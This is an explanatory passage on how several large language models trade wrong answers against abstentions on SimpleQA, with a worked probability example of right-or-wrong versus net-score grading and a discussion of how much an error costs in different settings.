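The lecture notes describe a further test on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers ran each model twice on every question and had the same model judge whether its two answers agreed. If the answers agreed, the program returned the first one. Otherwise, it returned "I don't know". This produced fewer false answers but also fewer correct ones.

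In the three-town example, a model that draws Vienna, Graz or Linz with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 names the same town twice 38 percent of the time. If it answers only when two draws agree, it is right in 16 percent of all cases and wrong in 22 percent, compared with 38 and 62 percent when it answers every time. Abstaining when the draws differ therefore lowers its score under right-or-wrong grading from 0.38 to 0.16. It raises the net score, the share right minus the share wrong, from −0.24 to −0.06, though abstaining every time would raise it further, to 0.

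The real models followed this pattern, with the cautious versions scoring worse than the originals under ordinary grading and better when abstaining earned partial credit. When the researchers announced the partial credit in the prompt, all four models also abstained more often on their own, without retraining. Large models can therefore adjust at least roughly to a stated scoring rule, although Wu and colleagues' small model could not learn to follow an exact threshold.

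A single penalty does not suit every question. A net score with a penalty of 1 still encourages any answer that is more than 50 percent likely to be right. According to the lecture notes, a wrong birthday is usually harmless, but it could do harm if a hospital needs the date to confirm a patient's treatment. People who ask a chatbot about a composer rarely mention how much a mistake would matter, so the model has to use whatever threshold it learned in training.
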